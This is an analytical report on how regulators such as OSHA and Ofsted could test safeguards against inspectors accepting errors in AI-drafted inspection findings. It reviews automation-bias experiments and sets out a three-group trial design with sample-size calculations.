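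This imbalance can also mislead the agency about its own software. Suppose a tool wrongly strengthens 20 findings and wrongly weakens or omits another 20. If employers contest a quarter of the strengthened ones, the agency hears about five errors, all of them unfair to employers. The tool's developers might then make the prompts more cautious. Employers would contest fewer findings and the tool would appear to have improved, even if it now wrongly weakened or omitted 30 findings instead of 20.

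## Safeguards and how a regulator could test them

Contests of findings mostly reveal errors that hurt employers, so a regulator needs its own ways to catch other errors before it issues a finding. Researchers have tested some possible safeguards on doctors, trainee teachers and online volunteers. None of these experiments involved health and safety inspectors, which is one reason to run a trial before relying on the results.

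### Recording a judgment first

Ofsted has its inspectors enter their judgment of a children's home before the AI tool writes anything, so that the tool's text doesn't anchor their judgment. Psychologists call a step that makes people think before they accept an answer a cognitive forcing function.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at pictures of meals and chose which ingredient to replace to cut carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion immediately, with an explanation. Others had to answer first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see it. These are the results for meals where the AI was wrong:

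| | Followed the wrong suggestion | Chose the right ingredient |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestion shown immediately | 64% | 8% |
| One of the three forcing steps | 48% | 27% |
| No AI | n/a | 49% |

The forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions. The three steps did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no evidence that answering first works better than a simple pause. Across all the meals, including those where the AI was right, forcing made no significant difference.

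A newer experiment is closer to an inspector's work because participants had to give reasons. Yan (2026), in *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, asked trainee teachers to choose a teaching plan and a rationale for each of 12 classroom scenarios. Half of the AI's recommendations were misleading. Trainees who recorded their own answer before seeing a misleading recommendation had 1.91 times the odds of getting both the plan and the rationale right, compared with trainees who saw it first. That would, for example, raise a 40% success rate to 56%. When the recommendation was right, those who answered first did slightly worse. That difference could be due to chance, but the study was too small to rule out a real decline.

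Doctors in another trial did no better overall when they answered before seeing the AI's opinion than when they saw it first. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 doctors diagnosed written cases. They scored 75% without AI, 82% when they answered first and 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first. The gap between the last two could be due to chance, although doctors who saw the AI's opinion first did significantly better on the final diagnosis and next steps. Answering first took 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 when doctors saw the AI's opinion first. That 9% difference could also be due to chance, but it grew to about 15% and became significant when the researchers excluded participants who had not followed the instructions.

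The AI in that trial scored at least as well alone as the doctors did with its help, and the researchers planted no errors, so the trial shows what happens when the advice is mostly sound. In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, doctors with AI also did much better than those without it (57.5% against 37.2%), and they rarely abandoned a correct answer after seeing the AI's. Recording a judgment first is best understood as a precaution that takes some time on every finding and helps when the draft is wrong.

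Requiring inspectors to judge first also seems to work only when they have enough time. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints*, Zhi, Kumar and Lee (2026) asked 393 people to read conflicting documents and write a reasoned decision, a task fairly similar to writing a finding from a file. Given 30 minutes, people who started without a language model wrote better essays than those who had one from the start, but given 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones. An agency that required inspectors to judge first but kept a demanding quota might therefore end up with worse findings.

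Adding questions for the inspector to answer is less promising. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested such questions on 214 people reviewing AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Participants were asked to identify the plan's assumptions, to consider what would happen if a step changed, to do both, or just to review the plan. Those who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest faulty drafts, but they did not do significantly better than those with no extra questions. After the researchers adjusted for differences between participants, looking for assumptions appeared to make people less accurate than plain review.

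### Why the facts remain exposed

An inspector who has entered a grade of "serious" can check the draft's grade against it. But the inspector has not recorded answers to smaller questions, such as whether the foreman was present or whether Worker B's statement belongs in the finding, so on those points the draft is still the first version the inspector sees.

The recorded judgment can also influence the model. Everett and colleagues noticed this when doctors pasted their own answers into the software along with the case. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's supposedly independent analysis included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when it had not received the doctor's answers. The prompt had told the model to analyze the case before considering the doctor's views, according to an earlier version of the paper, *From Tool to Teammate* (2025). The model was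 a version of GPT-4, and newer ones may follow such an instruction better.

Suppose the trench inspector enters "serious, employer knew" and the software passes this judgment to the model. The model might then include the foreman's arrival and Worker A's estimate but leave out the instruction to wait for a trench box. The inspector sees that the draft agrees with the judgment and feels reassured, but the agreement is little evidence that the judgment is right, because the model was given that judgment before it wrote the draft.

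Two changes would help. The software could store the inspector's judgment without giving it to the model, and the inspector could record the deciding facts along with the grade. Yan's trainees recorded a rationale as well as a plan, and recording them first improved both. An inspector who has typed "don't know when the foreman was last here" is more likely to question a draft that implies he was there all morning.

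Another option is to show the AI's view only when it conflicts with the inspector's. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, people followed advice less when it appeared only after a disagreement. They kept a correct answer in 84% of the cases where wrong advice contradicted it, but they also kept a wrong answer in 41% of the cases where the advice was right. Overall accuracy did not change significantly.

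### Linking each sentence to the evidence

A drafting tool can link each sentence to the note, photograph or part of a recording that supports it. This mainly addresses invention, because an invented interview would have no source to link to. It could also expose hardening, if the inspector reads the source closely enough to notice an "I think" that the draft left out.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues tested an AI system that cited its sources. Forty-six doctors answered questions about skin conditions, then saw the system's answers and sources. They judged whether the sources supported the system's answers and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

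Doctors who had started with the right answer kept it in 23 of 25 cases when they thought no source supported the AI's wrong answer, but in only 8 of 23 when they thought at least one did. These numbers are small. The doctors also rated the sources themselves, and some may have rated a source generously because the AI's answer had already persuaded them. The experiment had no group that saw the answers without sources, so it can't show how much including sources affected the doctors' decisions.

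In the trench example, the software could link the draft sentence "The foreman was present during the inspection" to the inspector's note "Foreman arr. as I left". A hurried inspector might accept the link because the note is real and mentions the foreman. The inspector would notice the difference more easily if the note appeared beside the sentence than if it had to be opened through a link. Neither method would reveal what Worker B said, because the draft has no sentence about it.

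### Leaving severity and required actions blank

A draft with no grade or deadline can't directly anchor the inspector on either. The strongest support for this safeguard comes from *Augmentation or erosion?*, which describes how radiologists rated far fewer mammograms correctly when the software suggested a wrong category. Ofsted already leaves the requirements section of children's home reports to the inspector.

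A blank also lets an inspector leave a question open. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that, in one experiment, AI advice reduced the share of questions on which people withheld judgment by about 16 percentage points. They also became more confident and less accurate. Raising the stakes did not significantly change the effect on withholding judgment. If a draft fills in employer knowledge, an inspector may be less likely to write that the evidence does not settle it.

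The surrounding text can still suggest the answer. An inspector who has read that employees "were likely to be crushed" will probably not enter "minor" in the blank severity field. The inspector should therefore fill in severity before reading the draft, which combines this safeguard with the first one. Leaving a field blank may also lead inspectors to trust the rest of the draft more, if they assume that the tool leaves out whatever it can't do well. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) offers a way to test this. Participants made six decisions with an AI that either always gave advice or sometimes gave none, and the researchers then measured how readily they accepted its advice on two more decisions.

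### Showing what the draft left out

The software can reveal omissions by displaying the inspector's notes and graying out every line that the draft uses. In the trench case, Worker B's statement would stand out because there are so few notes. In a file with hundreds of recorded facts, most would not be grayed out, and few inspectors would read them all.

A model could rank the unused facts by importance, but it might overlook the same fact it omitted from the draft. Even the leading models in the Chinese benchmark were poor at finding contradictions in evidence. A narrower rule may work better, such as always showing unused statements by workers and managers, however the model ranks them. None of the experiments described here tested such a display, and it can't show anything the inspector failed to write down.

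### Planting errors

A regulator can plant errors in drafts to measure how well inspectors review them, and possibly to keep inspectors alert. If an inspector normally encounters a serious error about every five weeks, adding one planted error every two weeks would mean encountering an error, real or planted, about every ten days.

*Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, a clinical review, similarly suggests training staff with deliberately wrong AI recommendations. This is a recommendation rather than a result, and evidence that planted errors improve later reviews is harder to find than evidence that people miss them.

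If the only errors an agency plants in drafts are wrong street names and impossible dates, inspectors will learn to look for those. It also has to plant omissions by deleting relevant facts. The software must stop any finding that still contains a planted error, show the inspector the error and label it in the file. Otherwise a false statement could reach an employer, or a lawyer could later discover that the agency had inserted one.

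### A second reader and a second model

A second reader who sees only the notes and photographs is more independent than a supervisor who reads the same draft as the inspector. The second reader would briefly write down the deciding facts and a severity grade, then compare them with the finished finding. Ofsted plans a similar check for the on-site test of its survey tool, in which a quality assurance inspector will read the responses before using the software.

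Sampling keeps the extra work manageable. A 20-minute second reading of one finding in ten adds an average of two minutes per finding. But sampling measures how often errors get through and doesn't stop most of them, so the agency might have a second reader check every finding that carries a large penalty. A second reader can't spot a hazard missing from the notes, so the agency would have to send a second inspector to the site to find it, as King County did.

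A second model is cheaper and can check every draft. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave 72 doctors six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a traffic light with an accuracy rating averaged from three models of different families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9. Because they saw both kinds of information, the trial can't show how much of the gain came from the traffic light.

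Inspectors could also stop reading drafts that get a green light. Suppose 4 of 100 drafts contain an error, and the second model flags 70% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 12 drafts, of which about 3 would be faulty. If inspectors correct 90% of the errors in the flagged drafts but skim the rest and catch nothing, about 1.5 errors get through. If they had read all 100 drafts and caught 60% of the errors, 1.6 would have got through. In this example, the second model saves a lot of reading but hardly improves the findings. To improve them, inspectors would have to keep reading the drafts that get a green light.

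### A trial with three groups

These safeguards could work differently for people who have stood beside the trench, so a regulator should test them on its own inspectors. The main comparison needs three randomly assigned groups:

1. Inspectors in the first group write findings by hand.
2. Those in the second edit a draft made from their own notes.
3. Those in the third record a grade and the deciding facts, then edit a draft from a model that has not seen either.

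Each inspector could visit five training sites, where the agency has set up about ten hazards per site, and write up the findings two days later. The delay reflects how inspectors often draft after their memories have begun to fade. In the second and third groups, researchers would plant ten errors in each inspector's drafts, covering invention, omission, hardening and wrong rules.

The first group writes its findings by hand, so it has no drafts in which to plant errors. A panel would therefore compare all three groups by counting the errors in their final findings, excluding the planted ones. The panel would know the sites but not who wrote each finding. Without this step, the trial could show that the third group reviews better than the second without revealing that both do worse than the first.

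| Measure | How to obtain it | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | Share of planted errors that inspectors correct | Inspectors may expect more errors than in normal work |
| Missed hazards | Compare findings with the list of hazards at each site | A hazard may be missing from the notes or lost in the draft |
| Agreement | Kappa between inspectors at the same site | Shared errors raise it |
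| Severity | Compare grades with the panel's | Averages can hide errors in both directions |
| Time on site | Time visits and writing separately | Managers may fill saved time with extra visits |
| Survival on contest | Follow real findings through to a decision | Employers contest only some findings |

A regulator should measure how well inspectors detect problems separately from how well they grade severity, because AI can affect the two differently. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering* (2026), novices checked software requirements for defects. With ChatGPT's help, they detected defects less accurately, but they graded the severity of those they found about as well as before and took about as long. Measuring only time and severity grading would have missed the drop in detection accuracy.

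Training sites can't show how long inspectors stay on a normal visit or whether their findings are upheld when employers contest them, so the agency would have to follow the same groups of inspectors on real inspections. Collecting enough contest results would take a long time. Detecting a fall from 80% to 70% in the share of contested findings that are upheld would require about 290 contested findings per group, even before allowing for differences between inspectors. If employers contest one finding in 20, each group would have to issue about 5,800 findings.

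### How many inspectors the trial needs

Suppose inspectors who record a judgment first catch 60% of planted errors, and those who only edit catch 45%. The agency wants an 80% chance of detecting a difference that large (the trial's power) and accepts a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none. The standard formula is

> errors per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.45 × 0.55) ÷ (0.60 − 0.45)²

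The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The answer is about 170 errors per group.

A sample of 170 errors per group would be enough if each error went to a different inspector. The agency learns less when one inspector reviews ten errors, because a careful inspector tends to catch more of them than a careless one. If results from the same inspector have a correlation of 0.1, the agency has to multiply 170 by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1, or 1.9. That gives about 323 errors per group, which requires 33 inspectors per group and 99 in all.

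Planting more errors per person reduces the number of inspectors, but by less and less:

| Errors per inspector | Errors per group | Inspectors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 238 | 48 |
| 10 | 323 | 33 |
| 20 | 493 | 25 |

More errors also make the drafts less realistic. Ten errors in 50 findings is one in five, close to the rate in Biro's experiment with doctors and far above what a good tool should produce. At one error in 50, each inspector would have to review 500 findings to see ten errors, which would take almost a year at ten findings a week. An agency could run the shorter trial first, then plant errors at a lower rate in normal work to see whether the catch rate falls.

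Ninety-nine inspectors would be about 13% of OSHA's inspectors in June 2025, which is a serious commitment. The 30 inspectors in CQC's voice pilot would not have been enough for one group. Smaller regulators could run a trial together or accept that they can detect only larger differences.

### Edit counts, satisfaction and Ofsted's measures

Edit counts are a poor substitute for a trial, although software can collect them automatically. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) proposes a more refined measure, the similarity between the final text and the AI's suggestions, which could identify inspectors who accept everything. Both measures can mislead, because a perfect draft needs no edits and an inspector can make many useless edits to a bad one. For example, an inspector who polishes 20 sentences but leaves the foreman's location wrong will look more diligent than one who corrects only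 the foreman's time of arrival.

Users' satisfaction with a safeguard can be a misleading guide to how well it works. Buçinca and colleagues found that people gave the lowest ratings to the designs that best protected them from wrong advice. In the experiment by Ghosh and colleagues, participants found the what-if question more helpful, but those who looked for assumptions accepted fewer faulty drafts. In the trial by Zhi and colleagues, the groups rated their own critical thinking almost the same, even though their essays differed. Inspectors' opinions can still show whether a tool is slow or awkward, which matters because inspectors may avoid a tool they dislike.

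Ofsted lists three measures for its writing assistant: running time, inspectors' satisfaction and a comparison with earlier human drafts, using 20 cases. For the survey tool, Ofsted also compares the output with the findings testers expected, which is a better check because it can reveal omissions. These measures are reasonable for early development, when the main question is whether the software produces usable text, but none of them tests whether an inspector notices errors in it.

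Twenty cases would also be too few to measure how often inspectors catch errors. If Ofsted planted one error in each case and inspectors caught 12, the estimated catch rate would be 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 81%, so Ofsted could not tell a catch rate of 60% from one of 45%.

Ofsted's planned private trial on live inspections is a good opportunity to collect better evidence. Inspectors will have visited the homes and will remember them. The drafts will stay out of published reports, so Ofsted could plant errors in them without those errors reaching the public.
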